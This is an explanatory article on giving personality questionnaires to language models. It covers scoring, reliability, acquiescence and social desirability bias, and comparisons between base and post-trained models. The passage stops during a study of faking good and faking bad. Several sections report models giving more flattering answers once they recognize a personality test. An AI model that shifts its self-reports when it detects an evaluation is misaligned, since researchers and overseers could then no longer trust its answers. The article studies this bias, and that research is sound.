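# Personality surveys of language models and the biases of simulated respondents

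## What is a personality survey, and how is one given to a language model?

A personality survey is a questionnaire that turns a person's ratings of short statements, such as "I am the life of the party", into scores on a few broad traits. Psychologists call the questionnaire an inventory and each statement an item. They have used inventories for decades to study how people differ and what those differences predict about health, work and politics. In recent years researchers have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Some of these researchers want to describe the model itself. Others tell the model to answer as an invented person, or use it in place of human respondents because it is quicker and cheaper. In either case the model's scores look just like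 a person's, but it is hard to know what they mean.

### The Big Five and the main inventories

Most of this work uses the Big Five, a set of five broad traits. Extraversion includes being talkative, energetic and assertive. Agreeableness includes being sympathetic and kind, and conscientiousness includes being organized and thorough. Neuroticism is a tendency to be tense, moody and anxious; some inventories score it in reverse and call it emotional stability. Openness, which some inventories call intellect or imagination, covers wide interests and a lively imagination.

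Psychologists derived the traits statistically, not from a theory of the mind. They started from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people's languages have words for the characteristics they care about in one another. They collected ratings of people on many such words and used factor analysis to find groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Srivastava explains in a University of Oregon guide to measuring the traits that an assertive person need not be talkative, but talkative people usually are assertive, so both characteristics belong under extraversion. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg coined the name "Big Five". The early samples were mostly American and Western European, and researchers still argue about how well the five groups hold up elsewhere. It is even less certain that the groups apply to language models, because the Big Five summarize how people differ from one another,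 and nothing in their derivation guarantees that models differ in the same five ways.

Three inventories come up often. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, has 44 short phrases and takes a person five to ten minutes. According to *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017), expert judges went through a list of 300 adjectives and picked those that belonged to one of the five traits. The inventory's makers tested this selection on observers' ratings of other people, then expanded the remaining adjectives into phrases such as "Is outgoing, sociable".

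The *International Personality Item Pool*, or IPIP, is a public collection of more than 3,000 items that anyone may copy, edit or translate without permission. Goldberg wrote most of them. Researchers have built hundreds of scales from the pool, including a widely used 50-item Big Five questionnaire with ten items per trait and a 20-item short form, the Mini-IPIP. Because the items and their scoring keys are on the open web, a language model's training data very probably included them.

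The IPIP-NEO-300 is the longest of the three and copies the structure of a commercial inventory, the NEO PI-R. It scores the five traits and six narrower components of each, called facets. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) explains how Goldberg chose the items. Goldberg correlated answers to all 1,252 items then in the pool with people's scores on the 30 commercial facets. For each facet, he took roughly the five items with the strongest positive correlations and the five with the strongest negative ones, then replaced near-duplicates, items that did not fit the theme and items that made the scale less consistent. Johnson later cut the inventory to 120 items, four per facet.

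### Scoring four items by hand

An IPIP respondent rates each item from 1, "very inaccurate", to 5, "very accurate". Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. Under IPIP's scoring rule, the scorer leaves forward-keyed answers unchanged and subtracts reverse-keyed answers from 6, so 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4.

The Mini-IPIP extraversion scale has four items, two of each kind. Here are the answers of two made-up respondents.

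| Item | Keying | Anna's answer | Anna's score | Ben's answer | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | forward | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | | 16 | | 12 |
| Mean | | | 4.0 | | 3.0 |

Anna's score of 4.0 is fairly extraverted. Ben agreed with all four items, even though they form two contradictory pairs, so he scored exactly at the midpoint. If all four items had been forward-keyed, he would also have scored 4.0, and the scores could not have distinguished him from Anna.

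A score of 4.0 means little until one knows how other people score. IPIP suggests calculating the mean and standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of a comparable sample and treating any score within half a standard deviation of the mean as average. If Anna's sample had a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, her score would be one standard deviation above the mean, which counts as high. Published tables of such figures are called norms. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) provides norms by age, based on 18,591 people. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* warns against using ready-made norms, because it is rarely clear that one's own respondents belong to the population behind them. A language model belongs to no such population, so comparing it with human norms shows only where its answers would fall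 among people's answers.

### Consistency, validity and two kinds of bias

Before trusting a scale, psychologists check its internal consistency, meaning how strongly its items move together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item *i* across respondents, and σ_X² is the variance of the total score. If four items each have a variance of 1 and the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 0. If each respondent gives all four items the same score, the total has a variance of 16 and alpha is 1. An average correlation of .45 between items gives a total variance of 9.4 and an alpha of about .77, which is also the figure IPIP lists for the extraversion scale above. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least .70.

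Alpha has two weaknesses that matter for language models. It rises with the number of items. On a 60-item trait scale like those of the IPIP-NEO-300, an average correlation of only .10 between items gives an alpha of .87. It also requires variation between respondents, so a researcher testing one model that always answers the same way must create some. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, did so by giving each model 1,250 versions of the test, made from 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to garden..."), five ways of introducing an item and five wordings of the rating scale. Their alphas therefore describe how answers vary together across prompts rather than across people.

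A consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the trait they are supposed to reflect. Convergent evidence for it is that two scales for the same trait, such as extraversion, agree, and discriminant evidence is that they agree less with scales for other traits. A third kind of evidence, criterion validity, is that scores are related to outcomes that theory connects to the trait. Serapio-García and colleagues tested this by correlating Big Five scores with 11 other questionnaires, checking, for instance, that agreeableness went with low aggression. Because these measures were all questionnaires, agreement among them shows that a model gives related answers to related questions, but not how it behaves when given a task. How well a score forecasts separately measured behaviour is called predictive validity.

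Ben's habit is called acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items whatever their content. It is one form of directional response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of content. Soto and John point out that equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items cancel acquiescence out in the scale score. Well-known inventories are not always balanced in this way. The openness scale of the BFI-44 has eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones. Johnson put internal consistency ahead of balance when he shortened the IPIP-NEO, and all four of his anxiety items are forward-keyed.

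Social desirability bias, a shift towards answers that society approves of, is harder to deal with. Balanced keying does not help, because a respondent with this bias agrees with "Sympathize with others' feelings" and disagrees with "Insult people". Both answers raise the agreeableness score, so their answers look the same as a kind person's.

### One administration, step by step

For *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues gave seven questionnaires, including the 50-item IPIP, to nine models in April 2026. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model answered all seven questionnaires five times in English and five times in Chinese.

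A personality survey begins with instructions, and those written for people have to be changed for a language model. IPIP's sample questionnaire tells people to compare themselves with others of their own sex and roughly their own age. Shao and colleagues instead told the model to answer as the current AI model from its "usual stable tendencies", not to role-play, and to give only an option number, or "N/A" if an item had no stable counterpart in an AI. This is a sensible adaptation, although it assumes that the model has stable tendencies to draw on.

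Then the researcher decides how many items to show at once. Shao and colleagues sent every item as a separate request with no memory of earlier ones, which took 14,130 requests before retries. Serapio-García and colleagues also gave one item at a time, so that no answer could depend on another item. A researcher can instead put the whole questionnaire in one prompt or go through it in a continuing conversation. The model's earlier answers then become part of the text it is continuing, and a 5 for "Am the life of the party" makes a 1 for "Keep in the background" more likely. Internal consistency goes up, perhaps only because of this effect. A long run of items also makes it easier for the model to recognize a personality test, which can push its answers in a flattering direction. Separate requests avoid these problems, but they are less like the procedure behind human norms, because people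 always answer with the earlier items in mind.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer. At higher settings, it can answer the same question with a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Shao and colleagues left each model at its default temperature and used the five repetitions to show how much the answers varied.

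There are several ways to get a numerical answer from a model. The simplest is to let the model write a reply and look for a valid option in it. Where Serapio-García and colleagues had access to the model's internal probabilities, they took the option with the highest probability of coming next in the text. For other models, they used software that restricted the output to the permitted options. The last two methods always produce an answer, but they don't show how close the options' probabilities were. For example, a model that assigns 51% to "3" and 49% to "4" is simply recorded as answering "3".

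They also leave no room for refusal, which is a drawback because some items ask about experiences a model has never had, such as going to parties. Shao and colleagues allowed "N/A", but if the model refused, replied "N/A" or wrote something unusable, they asked again, up to five attempts in all, and kept the first valid number. Even so, 13.3% of items ended without a score. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and was about 25% on the IPIP extraversion items. Four refusals followed by a "4" are recorded as a 4, so these rates probably understate how reluctant the models were to answer. Each trait score is the mean of the remaining items, so a balanced scale becomes unbalanced if most of the missing items are reverse-keyed.

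IPIP reports that the order of items and the number of response options make little difference to people's results. This may not be true of models. When Shao and colleagues repeated the tests with a slightly reworded prompt, the results for the GPT-5.4 models changed little, while those for several other models changed more. But they ran the second wording two months after the first, so updates to the models may explain part of the change.

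### Base models and post-trained models

The answers also depend on the model's stage of training. A base model has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It responds to a questionnaire item by continuing the text in a plausible way, and the "you" in the item refers to nobody in particular. Post-training uses examples of good replies and ratings of the model's output to turn it into an assistant, so that "you" at least refers to a consistent character.

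Serapio-García and colleagues compared each model's IPIP-NEO results with its BFI results, which ought to agree. For the three base versions of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, the average correlation was about zero. For the post-trained versions, it was 0.59 in the smallest and around 0.8 in the two larger ones. Post-training was not always enough, since the correlation was only 0.28 for a small post-trained model from the French company Mistral. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the contrast between base and post-trained models explains why nearly all later work tests post-trained ones.

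Earlier attempts were less rigorous. Serapio-García and colleagues mention a test of OpenAI's GPT-3 on the HEXACO, an inventory with six traits, which found an inconsistent pattern of answers. Other researchers presented the questionnaire as an interview between a fictitious researcher and a fictitious participant, or used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types and which peer-reviewed personality research does not accept. In *Humanizing LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider the Myers-Briggs applicable to most models because it demands only a seventh-grade reading level, but being able to read the questions doesn't make the test valid. A second line of work began in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic backgrounds of people in an American election survey. They found that it reproduced the political attitudes of groups well and called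 the results "silicon samples", according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### Three uses that are easy to confuse

A researcher who wants to profile the model itself gives it the survey without assigning it a character, then records its default profile. The scores are useful if they remain stable when the wording changes and predict how the model behaves in other settings.

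Profiling a persona means telling the model to answer the survey as a described person, such as a shy and anxious accountant. The scores should then match the description, and the model's default profile should not matter.

A simulated respondent stands in for a person in a survey, and a silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents meant to represent a population. The simulated answers have to match those of real people in their average, their spread and the correlations between answers to different questions, so a believable character is not enough.

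Li and colleagues likewise separate assessing a model from simulating people with it, and say that the two need different standards, but studies mix them. Serapio-García and colleagues used 50 self-descriptions to create variation, and told the models to respond in a way that matched the description. Their results are therefore partly evidence about how well the models play characters, though readers often take them as evidence about the models' personality.

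The same trained network produces the answers in all three uses, so a bias found in one can also affect the others. Suppose a model tends to agree with any statement. On a balanced scale this tendency cancels out, and the model's default profile may look ordinary. If the model plays a calm persona and answers four forward-keyed anxiety items, the persona will come out too anxious. In a simulated opinion poll, where a question often has no reverse-keyed partner, the tendency inflates the percentage who agree. A preference for flattering answers could similarly make rude characters too polite and leave a simulated population with too few people who admit to prejudice. These biases don't always carry over, since a firm instruction to play someone else can override a default habit. But a good score in one use is not evidence that the habit is gone in the others.

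## What personality profile do language models report?

When a researcher gives a chatbot a Big Five questionnaire without assigning it a character, the answers usually describe someone kind, organized, calm and curious. Its extraversion scores are closer to an ordinary person's. Some tests have produced a much less flattering default profile, which may be partly due to their instructions.

### Nine models and 603,322 people

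In April 2026, Shao and colleagues ran the most detailed recent comparison of language models with people. They tested nine models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite from Google, and DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2 from Chinese companies.

For the human side, they used a public file of answers to the same 50-item IPIP questionnaire, released in 2018. It holds just over a million records. They kept the 603,322 that had a valid answer to every item and were the only submission from their internet address. Then they averaged each model's ten runs across the two languages and calculated how far the result lay from the human average:

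$$z = \frac{\text{model's mean score} - \text{human mean}}{\text{human standard deviation}}$$

If human scores follow a bell curve, a z of 1 puts a model above about 84% of people.

The models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect (openness), with the largest gaps in conscientiousness and emotional stability. The models' scores on these four traits also covered only a small part of the human range. Models and people overlapped most on extraversion.

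Some of that concentration is unsurprising, because the human scores come from hundreds of thousands of people, while the models' scores come from nine products that companies trained for much the same job. Nine experienced receptionists describing how they behave at work would probably give similar answers too.

The two largest gaps also come from incomplete questionnaires. After five attempts, 27% of the emotional stability items and 22% of the conscientiousness items still had no usable answer. The rate for the whole IPIP questionnaire was 17.8%, so agreeableness and intellect must have averaged about 7%. If the models mostly declined items they would otherwise have answered near the middle of the scale, scoring only the remaining items makes them look too extreme.

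The instructions may have added to the effect, because they told the models to answer "policy-sensitive" items under normal safety constraints, which discourage hostile answers.

Missing answers can't explain the whole pattern, because most models also scored low on scales from the other questionnaires, where fewer than 3.4% of the answers to each scale were missing. These scales measured willingness to harm some people for the greater good, making excuses for wrongdoing, support for some groups dominating others, and enjoyment of other people's pain.

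### How much the profile varies

Models from the same company sometimes had different profiles. The two Claude models were nearly identical and the two GPT-5.4 models were fairly similar, but the two Gemini models differed clearly, including on conscientiousness and emotional stability. Kimi-K2's answers showed the strongest support for dominance and inequality between groups.

These differences were consistent enough to identify a model. Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on four of the five runs, then used them to identify which model had produced the answers in the remaining run. The classifiers were right 81–83% of the time when they used all the questionnaire answers, compared with 11% for guessing. They were right 67–78% of the time when they used only the pattern of missing answers.

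A larger test seems to conflict with this result. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in scores. Both results can be true, because a classifier with 157 answers can identify a model by small quirks that recur on every run, even if those quirks don't make the model much more agreeable than others. The 3% figure is more relevant to anyone hoping to choose a chatbot by its Big Five scores.

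Not every group of models shows the favourable profile. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 post-trained models, many of them small. The models clustered near the midpoint of every trait once the analysis separated out their tendency to favour one end of the scale.

The models that Shao and colleagues tested tended to score higher on extraversion in Chinese than in English, and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and intellect. Averaging the scores over both languages hides these differences. Every model left more items unanswered in English, with overall rates of 17.2% in English and 9.5% in Chinese. Kimi-K2 left 34.1% unanswered in English and 6.5% in Chinese. Rewording the prompt changed scores most on a questionnaire about moral values, and changed the number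 of unanswered items most on the IPIP.

The sharpest contrast comes from *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models in Russian on 11 inventories. On the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older questionnaire that measures extraversion and neuroticism, almost all the models scored high on neuroticism. Google's Gemma 3 and GigaChat, from the Russian company Sber, had the highest scores, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had one of the lowest. Twelve models scored as introverts and ten as extraverts.

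The prompt may explain much of this. Fedorinina and colleagues told the model that it was a human taking a psychological questionnaire and asked for the first answer that came to mind, whereas Shao and colleagues asked for answers as an AI model and ruled out role-play. A model answering as an unspecified human may well describe an ordinary, rather anxious person. By the definitions used here, that is closer to a thinly described persona than to a default profile. But the two tests also differed in language, questionnaire and most of the models, and Fedorinina and colleagues put each whole questionnaire into one prompt, so we can't tell from these tests which difference mattered most.

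It is also unclear how high the neuroticism scores are by human standards, because Fedorinina and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale from 0 to 100 without a large human sample for comparison. In a side experiment, 15 people filled in the same inventories as the chatbots they regularly used. The chatbots reported less anxiety and depression than their users but scored higher on several hostility scales.

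Eighteen of the 22 models had raised scores on the Eysenck lie scale, which psychologists use to detect people who present themselves too favourably. Most of these models also scored high on neuroticism, which a tendency to give flattering answers doesn't easily explain, because someone trying to look good would probably play down their worries.

Fedorinina and colleagues also suggest that chatbots partly adapt to their users, citing correlations of 0.44 to 0.88 between each person's scores and their chatbot's across 40 scales. This evidence is weak because some scales produce low scores for nearly everyone and others produce high scores, so almost any person's profile will resemble almost any chatbot's to some extent. Comparing each person with a stranger's chatbot would show how much of the match is specific to the pair.

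### Where the favourable profile comes from

Post-training is a plausible cause of this profile, since it rewards polite, careful and even-tempered replies. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* by comparing six base models with their post-trained versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and dated from 2023 and 2024. None had more than eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by current standards. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). The researchers collected 27 answers to every item, with three repetitions for each combination of three general instructions and three temperatures.

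They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate the odds that a set of scores came from a post-trained model rather than a base model. The odds rose with openness (coefficient 1.48) and agreeableness (0.74) and fell with neuroticism (−1.20). When openness is one standard deviation higher and the other scores stay the same, the odds are e^1.48, or about 4.4, times as high. The same difference in agreeableness roughly doubles the odds, and in neuroticism it lowers them by about 70%. The paper interprets the coefficients as the number of standard deviations separating the two groups of models, which they do not measure. The result for agreeableness is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.44.

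| Trait | Models compared with people (Shao and colleagues) | Post-trained models compared with base models (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness or intellect | Higher | Higher |
| Conscientiousness | Higher, one of the two largest gaps | No clear difference |
| Extraversion | Most overlap with people | No clear difference |
| Agreeableness | Higher | Higher |
| Emotional stability | Higher, one of the two largest gaps | Higher (lower neuroticism) |

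Post-training could therefore explain four of the five traits, including the lack of a strong tilt on extraversion. Models probably lack that tilt because an assistant can be helpful without being especially outgoing or reserved. Conscientiousness is harder to explain. The newer models may have had more training in careful work than these small ones. The regression may also miss a change in conscientiousness, because a trait that rises together with openness and agreeableness can show little effect of its own.

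The shift is harder to interpret for two reasons. Base models often answer questionnaires incoherently, as Serapio-García and colleagues found with Llama 2, and answers that ignore an item's content produce scores near the midpoint of a balanced scale. Some of the shift may come from post-trained models starting to respond to what the items mean. Openness had the largest coefficient, but most of the Big Five Inventory's openness items are forward-keyed, so a model that became more inclined to agree with everything would score higher on openness.

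Post-training also made the scores less variable. The fall was statistically significant for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation, but not for agreeableness. Its size is uncertain because the latest version of the paper gives two sets of figures. The introduction gives 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60–66% across the traits, measured by median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the middle score).

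Favourable answers on different scales also went together more often after post-training. In the post-trained models, self-regulation scores rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell with neuroticism. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably linked to self-regulation. Han and colleagues note that most of the new links match findings about people. The same links would also appear if post-training simply taught a model to choose the more flattering answer on every scale. Extraversion had the strongest link to self-regulation, although studies of that link in people have had mixed results.

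That comparison covered only six pairs of small models, but newer work supports its general direction. Zierahn and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of models in their much larger collection and found that post-training shifted Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits. Neither comparison separates the stages of post-training, so it is unclear whether the shift comes mainly from the example replies or from the ratings. The tendency to report desirable traits may also depend partly on whether a model recognizes that it is taking a personality test.

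The models' own explanations are less useful here. Fedorinina and colleagues asked their models to explain their answers, and many of the explanations described simulating an emotionally balanced person and avoiding extreme ratings. This would explain a moderate, pleasant profile, but it fits poorly with the same models' high neuroticism scores. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at an answer.

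### What the profile would mean for a simulated survey

Simulated answers vary less than those of real people, which survey researchers call variance compression. If a researcher used a model with the default profile in place of human respondents, the average would be wrong, but the reduced variation would be a bigger problem.

Suppose people's conscientiousness scores average 3.4 on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.7, while simulated respondents' scores average 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.35. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, about 280 out of 1,000 real people would score below 3.0, compared with about one out of 1,000 simulated respondents. A study of people who miss appointments or forget to take their medicine would have almost no suitable simulated respondents. Subtracting 0.7 from every simulated score would correct the average, but only about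 130 out of 1,000 would then score below 3.0.

Correlations between traits and outcomes would shrink as well. If conscientiousness correlates at .30 with how much real people save, halving the spread of conscientiousness reduces the correlation to about .16, even when a one-point difference in the trait still goes with the same difference in savings. A researcher could wrongly conclude that personality hardly matters for saving, when the correlation is low because the simulated respondents are too much alike. Mixing several models would add only a little variety if differences between models make up only 3% of the variation in scores. Most researchers instead give each simulated respondent a persona, which has to move the model's answers well away from its default profile for the sample to include enough careless, anxious or disagreeable people.

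## Do models give more flattering answers when they can tell it is a personality test?

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found that eight models described themselves more favourably when given personality questions in batches than when given them one at a time. They concluded that models can recognize a personality test from a batch of questions and then shift their answers towards what society approves of. The shift is large and held up under several checks. The explanation is plausible but has weaker support, and nobody seems to have published a replication on models from 2025 or 2026.

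### The batch experiment

Salecha and colleagues used a 100-item IPIP questionnaire on the Big Five, with the usual five-point scale. They split the items into batches of 1 to 20 and opened a new session for each batch, so the model never saw its earlier answers. The instructions were much like those for people, with an added request to reply with exactly one number per item. They averaged the results of 30 trials. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 changed as follows.

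| Trait | Change in points | Change in human standard deviations | Score with one item at a time | Score with 20 items at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.77 | 1.40 | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.96 | 1.42 | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | +0.73 | 0.89 | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | +0.77 | 1.20 | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | −0.85 | 1.11 | 2.87 | 2.02 |
| Average size | 0.82 | 1.20 | | |

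To express a change in human standard deviations, the researchers divided it by the standard deviation of people's scores on that trait. For conscientiousness, the human standard deviation is about 0.676 points:

$$\frac{0.96}{0.676} \approx 1.42$$

A person who started at the human average and rose by that much would reach about the 92nd percentile. The change in extraversion is smaller in these units because people differ more on that trait, and it would move the same person to about the 81st percentile. Salecha gives a higher figure in Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), comparing the effect to an average person reaching the 90th percentile for extraversion after five questions. GPT-4's results don't support that figure, even for 20 questions.

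### Are newer models more biased?

Salecha and colleagues compared all eight models using batches of 10 items instead of 20, so GPT-4's average shift here is 1.06 standard deviations rather than 1.20. They also tested how often some of the models could tell that five random items came from a personality survey.

| Model | Shift from 1 to 10 items, in points | In human standard deviations | Recognized the survey from five items |
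|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 | over 90% |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 | over 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 | over 90% for Claude 3, version not stated |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 45% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 | not stated |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 | over 90% for Claude 3, version not stated |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | not stated |

The paper dates all its experiments to August–December 2023. That can't be right for Claude 3 and Llama 3, which Anthropic and Meta released in 2024.

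Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models shift their answers more. This is true within each company's range. Llama 3 shifted more than Llama 2, GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 more than OpenAI's older text-davinci-002, and Claude 3 Opus more than the smaller Haiku. The Llama pair is the most informative because both versions have 70 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

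But that leaves only three comparisons between an older and a newer model, from two companies. If a newer model were equally likely to shift more or less than an older one, all three would show a larger shift one time in eight. Release date predicts little between companies. GPT-4 came out a year before Claude 3, yet its shift was 1.7 times that of Opus and more than three times that of Haiku. The eight models show that the shift was common in 2023 and 2024, but they are not enough to show that it grows with each generation.

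Later results don't show a steady increase either. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports Big Five Inventory scores for three generations of OpenAI models. Average conscientiousness was 4.06 for GPT-3.5, 4.12 for GPT-4o and 4.69 for GPT-5. But extraversion fell from 3.78 to 3.15 and then 3.10, and neuroticism barely changed. These are ordinary trait scores, not shifts between two conditions, so they are only indirect evidence about the claim.

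### Does recognizing the test cause the shift?

The best evidence that recognizing a personality test makes a model's answers more flattering comes from telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers became more flattering even when the prompt contained a single item, by about as much as they did in batches of five. With only one item, neither a longer prompt nor a tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers can explain the shift.

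The comparison between models fits this explanation less well. Claude 3 recognized the survey about as reliably as GPT-4 and Llama 3, but the answers of both Claude 3 versions shifted much less. Claude 3 Haiku's answers shifted even less than those of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which recognized the survey only about half the time. Recognition may still be necessary for the shift, but something else must determine its size. A model that can identify a test when asked also doesn't necessarily use that information when taking the test.

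Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 answered neutrally until it could tell that the prompt called for a self-description. With one item at a time, all five of its averages were within 0.65 of the scale's midpoint, and with 20 items all five were further from it. A model with no particular reason to agree or disagree with an isolated statement about parties may simply answer 3. A batch of similar statements, or a sentence naming the survey, makes the purpose of the prompt clearer, and the model then answers in its usual pleasant character. In that case the batch would bring out the default profile rather than distort it. The averages can't confirm this, because a mean near 3 can also come from a mixture of 1s and 5s. The researchers have published the models' replies, so anyone could count how many of the single-item answers were 3s.

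Salecha and colleagues also ruled out simpler explanations for the shift. They paraphrased the items by hand and found a similar shift, so it doesn't depend on the exact wording in the training data. Paraphrased items are still recognizable as personality items, though, so this result doesn't show that the shift occurs without recognition. The results were nearly the same whether the researchers kept the items in their original order, shuffled them all or shuffled them within each trait. The shift also appeared at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

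Reversing the items reduced GPT-4's average shift from 1.15 standard deviations, when every item was forward-keyed, to 0.54, when every item was reverse-keyed. The standard questionnaire, which mixes the two kinds of item, gave a shift of 1.22 in this comparison. A tendency to agree, which Meyer and colleagues treat as separate from social desirability, can't explain the whole shift, because agreeing with reverse-keyed items would have lowered the scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. It doesn't explain the drop very well either, because if it did, the standard questionnaire's result should fall about halfway between the other two. The reversed items contained negations, and GPT-4 may have handled those less reliably or recognized the items less easily.

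### Current models can recognize a single item

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on items from four questionnaires in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. They gave the models a list of the traits or values each questionnaire measures and asked which one each item belonged to. The average score was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-5 scored 1.00 after rounding. Guessing would give 0.2 on the BFI-44. The researchers also asked the models for answers that would produce the lowest, middle or highest possible score. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

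If recognising a personality test is enough to cause flattering answers, a current model might give them from the first item. In a repeat of the batch experiment, the model's scores would then hardly change between batches of one item and batches of 20, and a strongly biased model would appear unbiased. In 2026, Shao and colleagues found favourable profiles even though they sent every item separately, which fits this possibility.

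The Russian-language test by Fedorinina and colleagues fits this pattern less easily. Each prompt contained a whole, openly labelled questionnaire, yet most of the models scored high on neuroticism, perhaps because the prompt also told them to answer as humans. The test had no condition that presented one item at a time, so we can't tell whether the scores would have been even higher that way.

A more direct test would be to hide what each item measures. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory in this way. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The models found the new items harder to classify, and their average score fell from 0.85 to 0.68. The share of variation in answers explained by the five traits fell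 from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. Recognition therefore seems to help models give matching answers to related items. This doesn't show whether the answers also became less flattering, but the rewritten items would be a good way to test that.

### Health questionnaires

The closest thing to a replication uses health questionnaires instead of personality items. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini in April 2025. The models answered four questionnaires, on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle, as "a random member of the public". Each model completed each questionnaire 100 times with one item per request and 100 times with all the items together.

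In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, presenting the items together made the answers significantly more favourable. On the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27 with higher scores meaning more symptoms, GPT-4o mini's average fell from 17.5 to 5.6 and o1's from 13.5 to 11.2. Both exceptions were on the alcohol use questionnaire, where GPT-4o hardly changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw all the items together.

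Presenting the depression items together made the scores more favourable and brought them closer to those of real people. The average score was about 3 in the German population survey that O'Malley uses for reference, whereas the models' scores indicated moderate to severe depression when each item was sent in a separate request. With separate requests, GPT-4o and o1 scored almost exactly at the midpoint of the depression scale, which could mean that they tend to choose middle answers for isolated items. O'Malley considers this explanation but notes that it doesn't account for alcohol use, where the two GPT-4o models scored near the bottom of the scale under the same conditions.

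### Faking good and faking bad

Psychologists study deliberate distortion by asking people to "fake good", as a job applicant might, or to "fake bad", as a defendant might to get treatment instead of prison. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave both instructions to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3. They measured the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy with TRAIT, a test that has about 1,000 everyday situations per trait and four possible responses to each, two of which express the trait. A model's score is the percentage of situations in which it chooses one of those two.

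The baseline prompt said that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other prompts described a situation without saying how to answer. To encourage faking good, one prompt described an application to work at a psychological treatment centre, and another described a court review of whether a prisoner was ready to return to society. To encourage faking bad, one described the selection of a senior manager who would make decisions that hurt employees, and another described an assessment that could lead to treatment instead of severe punishment.

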